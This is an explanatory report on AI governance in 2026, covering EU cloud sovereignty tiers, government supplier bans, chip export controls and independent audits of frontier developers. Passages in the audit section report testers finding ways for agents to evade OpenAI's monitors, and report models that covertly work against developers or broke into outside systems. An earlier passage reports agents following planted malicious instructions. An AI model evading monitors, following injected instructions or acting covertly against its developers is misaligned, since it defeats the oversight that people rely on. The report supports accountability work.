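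Vague rules make arbitrary decisions more likely. Apple tells developers that it will reject content that is "over the line" and defines that line by quoting a judge, "I'll know it when I see it". It also warns that new apps may lead to new rules at any time. Apple changed its guidelines in November 2025, in February 2026 and again in June, when it added duties on child safety and content moderation, according to ConductAtlas (2026).

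Defenders can reply that private businesses may choose their customers, and that anyone who dislikes the terms can go elsewhere. This argument is convincing for a video site with several competitors, but less convincing for an iPhone developer. It was weakest for Mythos in April, because Glasswing was premised on nobody else offering a comparable model.

The EU's Digital Services Act already limits some of this power. Platforms must give users reasons when they restrict content, and users can complain to the platform and take the dispute to an independent body. Those rights are designed for moderation decisions, so they probably would not help a hospital or a bank that an AI vendor had turned away. A vendor could voluntarily offer something similar by publishing its criteria, giving reasons for a refusal and letting someone outside the company review it. It could still close access immediately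 and hear appeals afterwards.

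## When do governments insist on domestic or trusted suppliers?

When a government depends on a foreign AI or cloud company, that company, or the state that has power over it, might read the government's data or cut off a service that citizens need. Governments therefore restrict suppliers mostly when they buy for themselves, and most strictly for defence, policing and similar work. The main exceptions are privacy orders against particular apps and controls on AI chips, because they also affect private customers.

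### Four meanings of sovereignty

"Sovereignty" can refer to at least four things, and a supplier can satisfy some of them while failing others.

| Meaning | What the government asks | A supplier that would worry an EU government |
|---|---|---|
| Location | Where is the data? | A cloud company that stores files in Virginia |
| Ownership | Who owns the supplier? | The German subsidiary of an American company |
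| Jurisdiction | Whose courts can compel the supplier to act? | A French company with a large American business |
| Control | Who can change the service or switch it off? | A European company whose software an American firm can disable remotely |

Location is the easiest of these to arrange, but it does not settle which countries have jurisdiction over the data. The CLOUD Act, a 2018 US law, requires cloud companies within reach of American courts to hand over data they possess or control, wherever they store it. If a US prosecutor gets a warrant for a Dutch official's emails, an American provider that stores them in Amsterdam may be able to challenge the warrant, but it can't refuse just because the servers are in the Netherlands. In 2025 a Microsoft representative told the French Senate under oath that the company could not guarantee that French data would never reach American authorities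 without French approval.

It is hard to know how often this happens. *Balancing sovereignty and innovation*, by the international law firm CMS, describes the practical impact as limited because legal safeguards apply and few cases have become public. Prosecutors do generally need a warrant based on probable cause to read someone's messages. The small number of public cases is less reassuring, because American courts can forbid a provider from telling its customer about a demand.

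A foreign government can also cut off a service without accessing any customer data. When US export controls took Claude Fable 5 offline in June 2026, European customers lost access too, and storing their data in Frankfurt would not have prevented it.

### The EU's four assurance levels

The European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (CADA), proposed on 3 June 2026, would sort cloud services into four "Union assurance levels" and require public authorities to buy services at the appropriate level. The proposal reports that three non-European companies control more than 70% of the European cloud market, and that European providers' share fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022.

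The European Commission's *Annexes to the Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) set out the criteria. Agence Europe's *European Commission wants European providers of cloud services to double market share* reports the Commission's estimate of how many public-sector uses would need each level. The Commission based this estimate on discussions with only three public authorities.

| Level | Who assesses the provider | Location and staff | Foreign control of the provider | Estimated share of uses |
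|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The provider itself | Company, equipment and data in the EU | Allowed | 70% |
| 2 | Independent auditor | Staff also in the EU | Allowed, if the provider shows that foreigners cannot read the data or disrupt the service | 20% |
| 3 | Independent auditor | Staff also EU citizens | Not allowed, unless the Commission has approved the foreign country | 9% |
| 4 | Independent auditor | As level 3 | Not allowed, and foreigners may not control the software either | 1% |

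Even at level 1, the lowest level, a foreign-controlled provider must guarantee that its home country does not require companies to report software flaws to the government before anyone is known to have exploited them. China has had such a rule since 2021, so a Chinese-owned provider would probably fail level 1, while an American one could pass.

A provider applies to the authority in the member state where it is based, which has 60 days to assess the evidence. Other member states then have 60 days to object, and the Commission settles any remaining dispute. Small and medium-sized companies skip this procedure at level 1, where their own declaration is enough.

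Each member state picks the levels for its public sector through a risk assessment:

1. It lists the public activities that use cloud services and contribute to "the preservation of public order". They must fall within sectors such as energy, health, public administration, defence or policing.
2. For each activity, it considers how sensitive the data is, what would happen if a foreign state gained unlawful access, and what would happen if the service stopped.
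3. It assigns the activity to level 2, 3 or 4. Everything that is not on the list stays at level 1.
4. It sends the results to the Commission, which can impose a different level.
5. If an existing service falls short, the authority moves to another one within 12 months.

Member states would repeat the assessment at least every two years. EU institutions would carry out their own.

The rules bind EU institutions and public authorities that buy cloud services for their own use. An authority may buy an unrecognised service if no adequate alternative exists, if a similar tender in the past year attracted no suitable bidder, or if complying would be disproportionately expensive. The proposal sets no threshold for this expense, so a reluctant ministry could probably rely heavily on the last exception. Private companies in critical sectors may carry out similar assessments voluntarily, but the Commission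 could later require some of them to do so.

None of this is law yet, because the European Parliament and the member states still have to agree on a text. According to Inside Global Tech's *The EU Cloud and AI Development Act in Depth* (2026), the sovereignty rules will probably be one of the main points of dispute. Jones Day's *European Commission's Proposed Cloud Sovereignty Framework Creates New Compliance Tiers* (2026) gives late 2027 as the target for final adoption. The rules would apply a year after the law enters into force, so authorities might not have to move their systems until 2029 or later.

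### Which level would a tax chatbot need?

Suppose a national tax authority runs a chatbot on the cloud of an American company's EU subsidiary, which keeps all the data in the EU. The right level depends on what the chatbot does. The levels below are estimates because the Commission has not yet written the detailed method.

| What the chatbot does | Likely level | Could the American-owned cloud host it? |
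|---|---|---|
| Answers general questions about forms and deadlines | 1 | Probably |
| Logs taxpayers in and discusses their returns | 2 | Perhaps |
| Helps investigators choose whom to check for fraud | 3 | No, unless the Commission approves the United States |

The chatbot that discusses tax returns is the hardest to classify. According to Agence Europe, the Commission believes a non-European company could qualify for level 2 by showing that no foreign state can interfere. For stored files, the company could let the tax authority hold the encryption keys. But a chatbot can answer a question only if the text is readable somewhere on the company's machines. Hardware that hides a computer's memory from its operator would help, but the auditor would still have to decide whether the American parent company was technically unable to read the text or had only promised not to.

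For level 3, the Commission can approve a foreign country only if, among other things, the country cannot force its companies to disrupt a service and it gives European cloud providers equal access to its public contracts. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible, said the US CLOUD Act makes it "very difficult" for American companies to reach this level, according to Agence Europe.

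The AI model inside the chatbot might be American even if the cloud were European. At levels 2 and 3, the provider would have to block any remote feature that could seriously disrupt the service, and have a plan for replacing foreign software. At level 4, no foreigner could control the software's development. It is unclear whether model weights count as "software" here. If they do, a level 4 chatbot probably could not use a model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

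### Is the proposal too weak, or discriminatory?

Warso and Irion (2026), in *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal*, argue that the proposed law is more likely to preserve Europe's dependence than to reduce it. About 70% of public-sector uses would stay at level 1 without anyone weighing the risks of foreign access or disruption. They also worry that the levels would become upper limits. In the University of Amsterdam's *EU plan for cloud and AI falls short on digital autonomy* (2026), Irion says the proposal could prevent public bodies "from consciously choosing a European alternative".

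The proposal is ambiguous about whether ordinary buyers may insist on more than level 1. Article 30 says that they "shall use" services recognised at that level, which could mean that they may not. But the Commission's explanation calls level 1 a "minimum requirement". Adding "at least" to the article would largely resolve the ambiguity.

Warso and Irion also recommend dropping "public order" as the condition for the higher levels, or at least defining it broadly. A broad definition seems safer. The World Trade Organization's procurement agreement limits how far the EU can shut out foreign bidders, but it has an exception for measures needed to protect public order, and the Commission relies on that exception. Dropping the condition would give foreign companies a stronger case against the law.

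The problem they identify in the rules on AI training is easier to fix. From level 2 upwards, foreign companies may not train AI on data "generated by using" the service. This wording does not clearly cover documents that customers upload, such as a taxpayer's payslips, and the rule does not stop a European provider from training on them. The annex on audit evidence mentions contract terms covering data "processed or generated", but it is only indicative and also covers only foreign-operated AI.

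EPRS's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026), a briefing by the European Parliament's research service, reports the opposite complaint from several mostly non-EU stakeholders, who consider the proposal discriminatory. Mondaq's *EU's Data Sovereignty Response to US AI Bans* gives them some support, noting that the level a provider can reach depends more on its corporate structure and home country than on its engineering. ICLE, the International Center for Law & Economics, accepts that reducing dependence is a legitimate aim but thinks the highest levels are based on a misunderstanding of sovereignty. It favours helping European companies grow, for example through deeper capital markets and faster electricity grid connections.

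The best defence of the restrictions is that they are narrow. If the Commission's estimates are right, American companies could still compete for up to 90% of public-sector uses. Level 3 is also open to companies from countries that meet the conditions. Level 4 is harder to defend as neutral, because it discriminates against foreign-controlled companies by excluding them regardless of the quality of their engineering or their home country's laws. Few governments, however, would consider that wrong when buying software for their armed forces.

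### Why did governments ban DeepSeek?

DeepSeek, a Chinese company, became famous in January 2025 for a cheap and capable chatbot. Within weeks, Taiwan, Australia and Texas barred it from government devices, and the Czech Republic banned it in public administration that July. Italy's privacy regulator blocked the service for the general public because it was dissatisfied with the company's answers about personal data, and South Korea's suspended new downloads for about two months, until DeepSeek changed its privacy practices.

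DeepSeek's chatbot fails all four tests of sovereignty for these governments. The company is Chinese, it stored users' data in China, it can change the service at will, and Chinese law requires companies to assist state intelligence work.

The case against DeepSeek's models is weaker than the case against its app. The company publishes its weights, so a ministry can run a model on its own computers, where nobody in China can read its questions or switch the model off. But the model would still have any flaws left by its training. CAISI reported in September 2025 that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as those built on American frontier models to follow malicious instructions planted by an attacker. CAISI is part of the US government, which competes with China, but other laboratories can repeat the test because the weights are public.

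### Can a domestic supplier be untrusted?

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic began over how the military could use the company's models. The Defense Department wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). Anthropic insisted on exceptions for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. President Trump ordered federal agencies to cut ties with the company, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth soon designated it a supply-chain risk, MeriTalk reported.

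The designation is more serious than losing a contract. Lawfare, a legal publication, explains that the government has two statutes for excluding risky suppliers. One covers Defense Department contracts, and the other could reach every federal contract. Both also let the government restrict a company's role as a supplier to other contractors. Only one earlier use of either statute was publicly known. Hegseth used both against Anthropic, so the company had to challenge him in two courts, according to its appeals court brief (Anthropic, 2026).

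| | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 (defence contracts) | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 (potentially all federal contracts) |
| Early decision | Blocked the designation in March 2026 | Declined to pause the designation in April 2026 |
| Main ruling | Unlawful (August 2026) | Lawful, by two votes to one (September 2026) |

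The San Francisco court found that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech and denied it a fair procedure beforehand. It also doubted that officials feared sabotage, because the department had kept negotiating with Anthropic and the government was discussing work involving Anthropic's Mythos model. The court accepted that the department could choose whichever AI vendor it liked.

The Washington court had said in April that Anthropic would probably "suffer some irreparable harm" while the case continued, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026). But in September the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, as the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). Anthropic has asked the full court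 to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

The majority's concern is reasonable. A developer decides in training what its model will refuse to do, and can change this in an update. An officer might find during an operation that the model no longer follows a lawful order. Running the model on the government's own computers would prevent unwanted updates, but would not change what the model was originally trained to refuse.

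However, this argument applies to every AI company, since all of them train their own models. Anthropic had stated its two limits openly, and a vendor that hid its limits would be more dangerous. The government also had milder options. Anthropic's lawyer told the judges that the Pentagon could decline to buy the model, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). It could also test each version before use and keep a second vendor ready. Before either court's main ruling, Lawfare agreed that Claude raised some concerns about reliability but found serious legal problems with the designation.

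European officials have much the same worry about American cloud providers. But Anthropic is an American company under American law, so the Pentagon was buying from a domestic supplier and still did not get the control it wanted.

### How do governments control chips?

A government can also control AI through the chips that run it. American companies, above all Nvidia, design most advanced AI chips, which gives the US government influence over foreign AI even where no American company supplies the cloud or the model. Control over chips can also limit what a thief could do with stolen model weights.

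The US Commerce Department has required licences for exports of the most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. It tightened the rules a year later, after Nvidia designed chips that fell just below the original limits. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued a rule that would have limited sales to most of the world, but the Trump administration withdrew it in May. In January 2026 the department loosened the rules for chips such as Nvidia's H200, agreeing to consider exports to China case by case instead of refusing them by default. These reversals make American chips a less dependable supply for allies as well as China.

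An export licence also does little once a buyer has the chip, because the buyer can smuggle it elsewhere. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, proposed that exported chips should have a way to verify their location. One method would work like this:

1. The manufacturer builds a secret key into each chip.
2. A trusted server in a known place sends the chip a random number.
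3. The chip signs the number with its key and sends it back.
4. The server checks the signature and measures how long the reply took.

Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a chip's reply reaches a server within 2 milliseconds, the signal has covered at most 400 kilometres there and back, so the chip is no more than 200 kilometres from the server. Suppose the server is in Singapore and the chip is meant to be in southern Malaysia. Shenzhen, in China, is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so a reply within 2 milliseconds rules it out, because a reply from there would take at least 26 milliseconds.

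A slow reply proves much less, since the network may be busy. Smugglers can delay a signal but cannot make it travel faster, so to fake a nearby location they would have to extract the key from the chip. They could also disconnect the chip so that it sends no reply. The exporter would then know that something was wrong, but not where the chip had gone. The check also misses remote use. If a Chinese company rented the chip over the internet, the chip would still pass because it would be in Malaysia.

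Chinese officials distrust location checks in foreign chips. In July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chip could be tracked or shut down from abroad. Nvidia denied that its chips contained backdoors or "kill switches". A chip can have a location check without an off switch, but a buyer would find it hard to prove that the switch was absent.

The US restricts sales of its best chips to China, and China has since limited purchases of foreign chips, including American ones. Reuters reported in November 2025 that officials had told new state-funded data centres to use only Chinese AI chips, and that centres less than 30% complete had to remove any foreign ones. American AI vendors' bans on Chinese customers give Chinese buyers another reason to look for domestic suppliers.

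### Do these rules buy independence?

The Commission's figures suggest that CADA would not make Europe much less dependent overall. The Commission wants European providers to have 30% of the European cloud market by 2035, up from about 15%, but their share reaches only 17% in its most optimistic scenario and falls to 10% in the pessimistic one, Agence Europe reports. A small effect is not very surprising, since the rules bind only public buyers and leave most of their purchases open to American companies.

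Moving systems and setting up a shared public-sector cloud would have a significant but affordable total cost of €820 million to €4.4 billion. A medium-sized municipality would pay €4.7 million to €6 million over five years, and a ministry €16.6 million to €18.6 million. These estimates could be too low if governments put more activities in the higher levels than the three authorities consulted by the Commission expected.

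The Commission also forecasts savings of €21 billion to €61 billion over ten years, far more than the costs. But a significant share of the savings would come from governments buying cloud and AI services together, with joint purchases growing from 2% of the total to 20%. Governments could buy jointly without excluding foreign suppliers, so the forecast is weak evidence that sovereignty requirements would save more than they cost.

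CADA's levels also don't cover hardware, so a level 4 service could run entirely on American-designed chips. Warso and Irion want the law to cover critical hardware too. Covering hardware is less urgent than controlling the cloud, because installed chips normally keep working after exports stop. But a European provider would eventually need replacements, and it has few alternatives to Nvidia.

The rules would do more to protect the few services where foreign access or a sudden shutdown would be most harmful. A police force that moved its files to a level 3 service would be much better protected from foreign courts and sanctions, even if Europe's market share hardly changed.

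Using a European-owned supplier does not by itself make a public authority independent. In an article featured in Legal Theory Blog's *Paziuk on Public Authority under the EU Cloud and AI Act* (2026), Andrii Paziuk argues that CADA treats the authority mainly as a buyer. But an authority such as a tax office also has to give reasons for its decisions, correct mistakes, step in when something goes wrong and be able to leave the service. If it cannot do these things with a European chatbot, it still depends on the supplier.

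One remedy is to keep a second supplier ready. CADA only requires governments to consider this, but Warso and Irion would make it the default. Maintaining two systems takes money and staff time, but it also protects an authority when a domestic supplier fails, raises its prices or refuses a particular use.

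## Who checks developers' claims, and how good are the checks?

A government that buys only from trusted suppliers still has to decide whether to believe their claims about their products. Outside reviewers checked frontier developers in much more depth in 2026 and found real problems. But developers mostly choose who checks them and can usually keep confidential evidence out of the published report.

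### Four kinds of check

People use "assurance" for several checks that answer different questions.

| Check | Question it answers | What a good result cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Model test | What can this version of the model do, and how does it behave? | How the company uses the model, or how a later version will behave |
| Company audit | Does the company do what it says it does? | Problems in areas the auditor did not examine |
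| Management system certificate | Does the company have a working process for managing AI risks? | That any particular model is safe |
| Conformity assessment | Does this product meet the requirements of a product law? | Anything about risks the law does not cover |

The pre-release work of CAISI and AISI is mostly model testing. Testing can reveal a dangerous ability, but a poor result doesn't prove that the model lacks one, because the tester may have been unskilled.

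The main certificate for AI management is based on ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023. A company must assign responsibility for AI, assess its risks and effects, set objectives, review the results and fix failures. A certification body checks documents and interviews staff, then normally returns each year until the certificate expires after three years. The standard doesn't specify how dangerous a model may be. Anthropic announced its certificate in January 2025, and its models still got into outside organisations' systems during tests in 2026. This doesn't necessarily mean the certifier made a mistake, because it had assessed how the company manages AI, not what each model would do in a hacking test.

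Conformity assessment comes from product safety law. Under the EU's AI Act, it applies to high-risk systems, such as hiring software, and not to general-purpose models themselves. The provider usually does the assessment itself. An independent "notified body" takes part mainly for AI in products that already need one, such as medical devices, and for some biometric systems.

### What would an auditor of a frontier developer need?

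The most detailed proposal is *Frontier AI Auditing* by Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026). They want auditors to use confidential information to verify developers' safety and security claims, and to examine the whole company. Several of them work for organisations that assess AI companies and could gain business from the proposal, but their account of what auditors need is convincing.

An auditor, like a government tester, needs several versions of a model, including one without safeguards. Records of training, incidents and release decisions show whether the company followed its own rules. Interviews help because staff often depart from written procedures when a launch is late.

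An auditor with less access can assess one product correctly and still misjudge the company. For example, a developer might offer its safest chatbot for inspection while its staff use a riskier model internally, or it might protect its public service well but store model weights carelessly.

The auditor also needs a standard to audit against. Brundage and colleagues suggest the company's own policies, the law and the industry's best practices. A company's policy is a poor standard if it is vague, because a company that promises "appropriate" measures can call any measures appropriate. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes a better approach, in which evaluators try to verify or disprove specific safety claims.

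Independence and the right to publish are harder to arrange. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate. But an evaluator without equity may still depend on the company for fees or access. An unrestricted right to publish would also be unreasonable, since a report could help someone steal a model or copy a rival's methods. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving the full report to the company's board and sometimes to regulators, and publishing a redacted version.

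### Two levels of audit compared

The same paper defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). It recommends AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. The costs in the table are rough estimates.

| | AAL-1, limited assurance | AAL-2, moderate assurance |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | One AI system | One or more systems, plus the company's practices |
| Time | A few weeks to a few months | Several months or more |
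| Cost | $300,000 to $600,000 | About $1 million or more |
| Access to models | Queries to several versions, with safety filters on or off | Deeper access to key systems, with every safeguard removable; samples of training logs |
| Access to the company | Formal statements, an organisation chart, a few interviews | Safety documents, decision records, past incidents, interviews across departments |
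| Basis for conclusions | Largely the company's word | Mainly evidence the auditor gathers |
| What it can catch | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps in documents | Sloppy practices; cherry-picked test results; policies that staff ignore |
| What it can miss | Undisclosed models; differences between documents and practice | Problems in areas it did not sample; long-running concealment |

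Suppose a company says it releases a model only after the model's safeguards pass a set of tests. An AAL-1 auditor would read the release policy, run some tests and probably accept the company's account of the rest. An AAL-2 auditor would also repeat some of the company's tests, check that the released model is the one the company tested, and ask engineers whether anyone had overruled the policy.

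An AAL-1 audit of ChatGPT would not have covered the internal research model that did most of the damage in the Hugging Face break-in. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model could not have caught the problem, because the problem arose much earlier in development. An AAL-2 auditor who arrived in June might have found the warning OpenAI staff raised in late May, but only by choosing to look at the right team's records.

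Neither AAL-1 nor AAL-2 would reliably detect deliberate deception. AAL-3 would give auditors years of continuous access and the authority to examine anything. AAL-4 is meant to catch active cheating by a company or by a country bound by a treaty. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought AAL-4 might be ready in late 2027 if heavy investment began soon.

### Where do governments require outside checks?

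| Place | Outside check | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose models with systemic risk | Independent evaluators test the model | The Code of Practice requires it of signatories, with exceptions |
| EU, high-risk systems | Conformity assessment, mostly by the provider | Postponed to December 2027 or August 2028 |
| California and New York | None, but large developers must disclose how far outside evaluators took part | California since January 2026; New York from January 2027 |
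| Illinois | Yearly independent audit of large developers | From January 2028 |
| United Kingdom | Support for a market in assurance services | Voluntary |
| Singapore | Testing tools and trials with outside testers | Voluntary |

The EU's Code lets a company skip the outside evaluation if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if the company searches early for a qualified evaluator and can't find one. The second exception is practical, but it makes the duty weakest where evaluators are scarce. Illinois has the only compulsory company audit in the table, but it covers only the state's documentation rules. California has even less verification, and according to the Carnegie Endowment's report on SB 53, the state will need to strengthen its system of evaluation and assessment.

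Britain published a roadmap for third-party AI assurance in September 2025. The government treats assurance as an industry to develop, with an £11 million innovation fund and a group of experts to write a voluntary code of ethics and a skills framework. The roadmap addresses the shortage of good assessors better than any of the American laws do, but it does not require developers to hire them.

Singapore has more practical experience checking ordinary AI products. Its AI Verify programme, launched in 2022, offers a testing toolkit and a list of processes to check, but sets no pass mark. In 2025, its Global AI Assurance Pilot paired 17 organisations that used generative AI with 16 specialist testers. The trials focused more on applications, such as a company's customer service chatbot, than on the frontier models underneath. *AI assurance emerges as the operational backbone of AI governance*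 (Galvez, 2026) reports that speakers at a Singapore summit in May 2026, including the head of the AI Verify Foundation, called for continuous testing of AI agents and for accredited outside assessors.

The technical standards for the EU AI Act's high-risk rules are unfinished, though the European Commission originally wanted them by April 2025. Until they are finished, two assessors can examine the same hiring software and reasonably disagree about whether it is accurate enough. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not solve this, because the Act requires a quality system aimed at product safety, and European standards bodies decided to write a separate standard for that system.

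### METR's work at Anthropic

The nonprofit METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports since October 2025. For the first review, Anthropic gave METR unredacted internal documents, answered its written questions and let it interview key employees. Brundage and colleagues count that review among the first AAL-1 audits.

The next reviews were more critical. In May 2026, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automating AI research. A staff survey that Anthropic cited was weak evidence, partly because of its small sample and the way it framed the questions. METR also noted that the report relied heavily on internal tests and monitoring that the public could not see.

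METR then got a much closer look at Anthropic, where its staff worked from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on computing, headcount and AI use. The team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, which comes to roughly half a person-year of work. On 15 October Anthropic announced it was giving METR "employee-like access". Six METR employees received Anthropic equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

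METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. This estimate is quite uncertain. METR would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3 times, and its estimate fell to 1.4 times when it included other developers' models. It guessed that AI caused about 80% of the speed-up.

It also judged that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration. The public version said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's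 own indicators.

The gap between 1.97 and 2 is trivial, but the public report would have left readers more confident than Anthropic was. Only someone who had seen both versions could point this out. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold.

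METR took no payment from Anthropic, although it received free tokens, which it used mostly for data analysis. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company said this evidence could speed up other AI developers. That is a plausible safety reason, but the redactions could also protect Anthropic's commercial lead. METR could publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing, so readers know that evidence was removed but cannot check METR's reasoning.

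Five days after METR published, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on its observations of current models. METR may well have influenced the decision, but the filing's reasoning differs from METR's point about the July models.

### Testing OpenAI's monitors

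In another exercise, one person from METR and one from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI, spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to watch its AI agents. METR published the results on 22 October. The testers found several ways for an agent to avoid the monitors. They also found that when the exercise began, OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns by trial and reward.

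OpenAI now monitors every such run for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, according to its *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026). The exercise probably contributed to this change, though the Hugging Face attack had separately given OpenAI an urgent reason to make it. Earlier in the year, a METR employee had spent three weeks testing part of Anthropic's monitoring and also found several new weaknesses. It is encouraging that such small teams can find so much, but the number of weaknesses in these companies' monitoring is not.

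### OpenAI's four embedded assessors

In September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". On 16 November the company named its first four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table draws on the assessors' announcements and on OpenAI's plans as quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

| Assessor | What it will examine | How it will work |
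|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI could detect it | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers, and publishes some findings |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Sets its own priorities within that run |
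| Transluce | How well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks from early December; one public report |

Transluce has published the terms of its pilot assessment at OpenAI in unusual detail. According to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce takes no payment, while OpenAI covers the computing and provides devices and desks. OpenAI approves the staff and decides on requests for more access. It can also ask for redactions of non-public information, and Transluce may say whether they affected its conclusions. The full report goes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

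OpenAI's terms for assessors who publish their findings have improved. Its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) said that OpenAI reviewed and approved assessors' publications for confidentiality and accuracy. Apollo Research says that OpenAI may now ask it to redact confidential information, but may not ask for a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the right to explain the limits of its work as essential.

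Assessors still see much less than an employee can, as Transluce itself says. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees.

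Two of the restrictions seem especially serious. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. If an engineer said that managers had ignored a warning, and OpenAI declined to confirm this, the public would learn only that OpenAI had declined to confirm something. Transluce cannot publish results about models that only OpenAI uses. If it found a problem in an internal model like the one behind the Hugging Face attack, it could tell the board committee but not the public.

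Mowshowitz welcomes the programme and thinks OpenAI chose credible assessors, but concludes that it does not keep Altman's promise. That conclusion is fair. OpenAI describes the programme as a pilot, and it and Transluce intend to follow their part with a broader assessment in early 2027. That assessment will be a better test of whether OpenAI is moving towards the promise or away from it.

### Can a developer's guest be independent?

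In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), the blogger SE Gyges argues that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that accountants with comparable ties would probably have to step aside. Gyges adds that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can withdraw METR's authority at any time.

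METR's record is some evidence that it is independent of Anthropic. It criticised two of Anthropic's risk reports in six months, which a captured reviewer would probably not have done. It is also funded by donations, with about $71 million in new commitments in the six months to August 2026, so it doesn't need Anthropic's fees. But it does need Anthropic to give it access. And during this period, METR and Anthropic agreed that the immediate risk of catastrophe was low. METR's independence would face a much harder test if it concluded that a profitable model was too dangerous to use.

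Goodfire's position at OpenAI is more awkward. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. He takes the refusal as a good sign about Goodfire's motives, but says the work looks a lot like contracting for OpenAI. The work may help OpenAI make its models safer, but it is weaker evidence for anyone else.

Financial auditors have struggled with similar conflicts for decades. Brundage and colleagues point to Enron and Wirecard, where auditors depended on a few large clients for most of their revenue, with disastrous results. They recommend that AI auditors disclose their financial relationships, use standard contracts and wait before taking jobs at companies they have audited. At AAL-3, someone other than the audited company would pay for the audit. They also propose giving an "auditor of auditors", modelled on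 the board that oversees American accounting firms, the power to withdraw a bad auditor's accreditation.

Accounting also shows the limits of these remedies. Conflicts of interest survived the American reforms that followed Enron. The public also tends to believe that an audit guarantees there is no fraud, while auditors promise much less. AI audits could easily create the same false confidence, especially at AAL-1. A three-week audit that finds no evidence of a dangerous ability is useful, but the company might advertise only that its model was "independently audited".

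The proposal leaves audits mostly to private firms, under government oversight. Brundage and colleagues doubt that most governments can hire enough experts or keep up with the technology, and they would rather not give one institution so much power over AI. A clear advantage of government inspectors, though, is that a company could not withdraw access granted by statute.

### Too few auditors, and results that expire

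The six companies in the White House accord have each agreed to hire an outside auditor by 31 December 2026. They have few auditors to choose from. METR is already working with Anthropic and OpenAI, and earlier in 2026 it assessed several companies for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Anthropic also uses SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consultancy Accenture. A shared auditor can compare companies, but each company has to trust it with secrets that would be useful to competitors.

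Accreditation would help buyers recognise competent auditing firms, but it would not quickly create more of them. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a lead auditor could hire specialists in areas such as biology and security. They also want legal protection for auditors who test models in good faith. Insurers and government buyers could increase demand by requiring audits, but this would be risky if demand grew faster than the supply of good auditors, because the easiest firms to add would be those that do superficial checks.

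The shortage is worse outside rich countries. Dias's *Closing the AI Assurance Divide* reports that 75% of the world's clusters of AI chips are in the United States, and that many assessors elsewhere lack the computing power to run large tests. Tests designed for one country may also not work in another. A common benchmark for bias leaves out caste, so evaluators in India had to adapt it, translate it into seven Indian languages and check the results by hand. A developer could truthfully report a good score on the original benchmark even if its product discriminates against Indians by caste.

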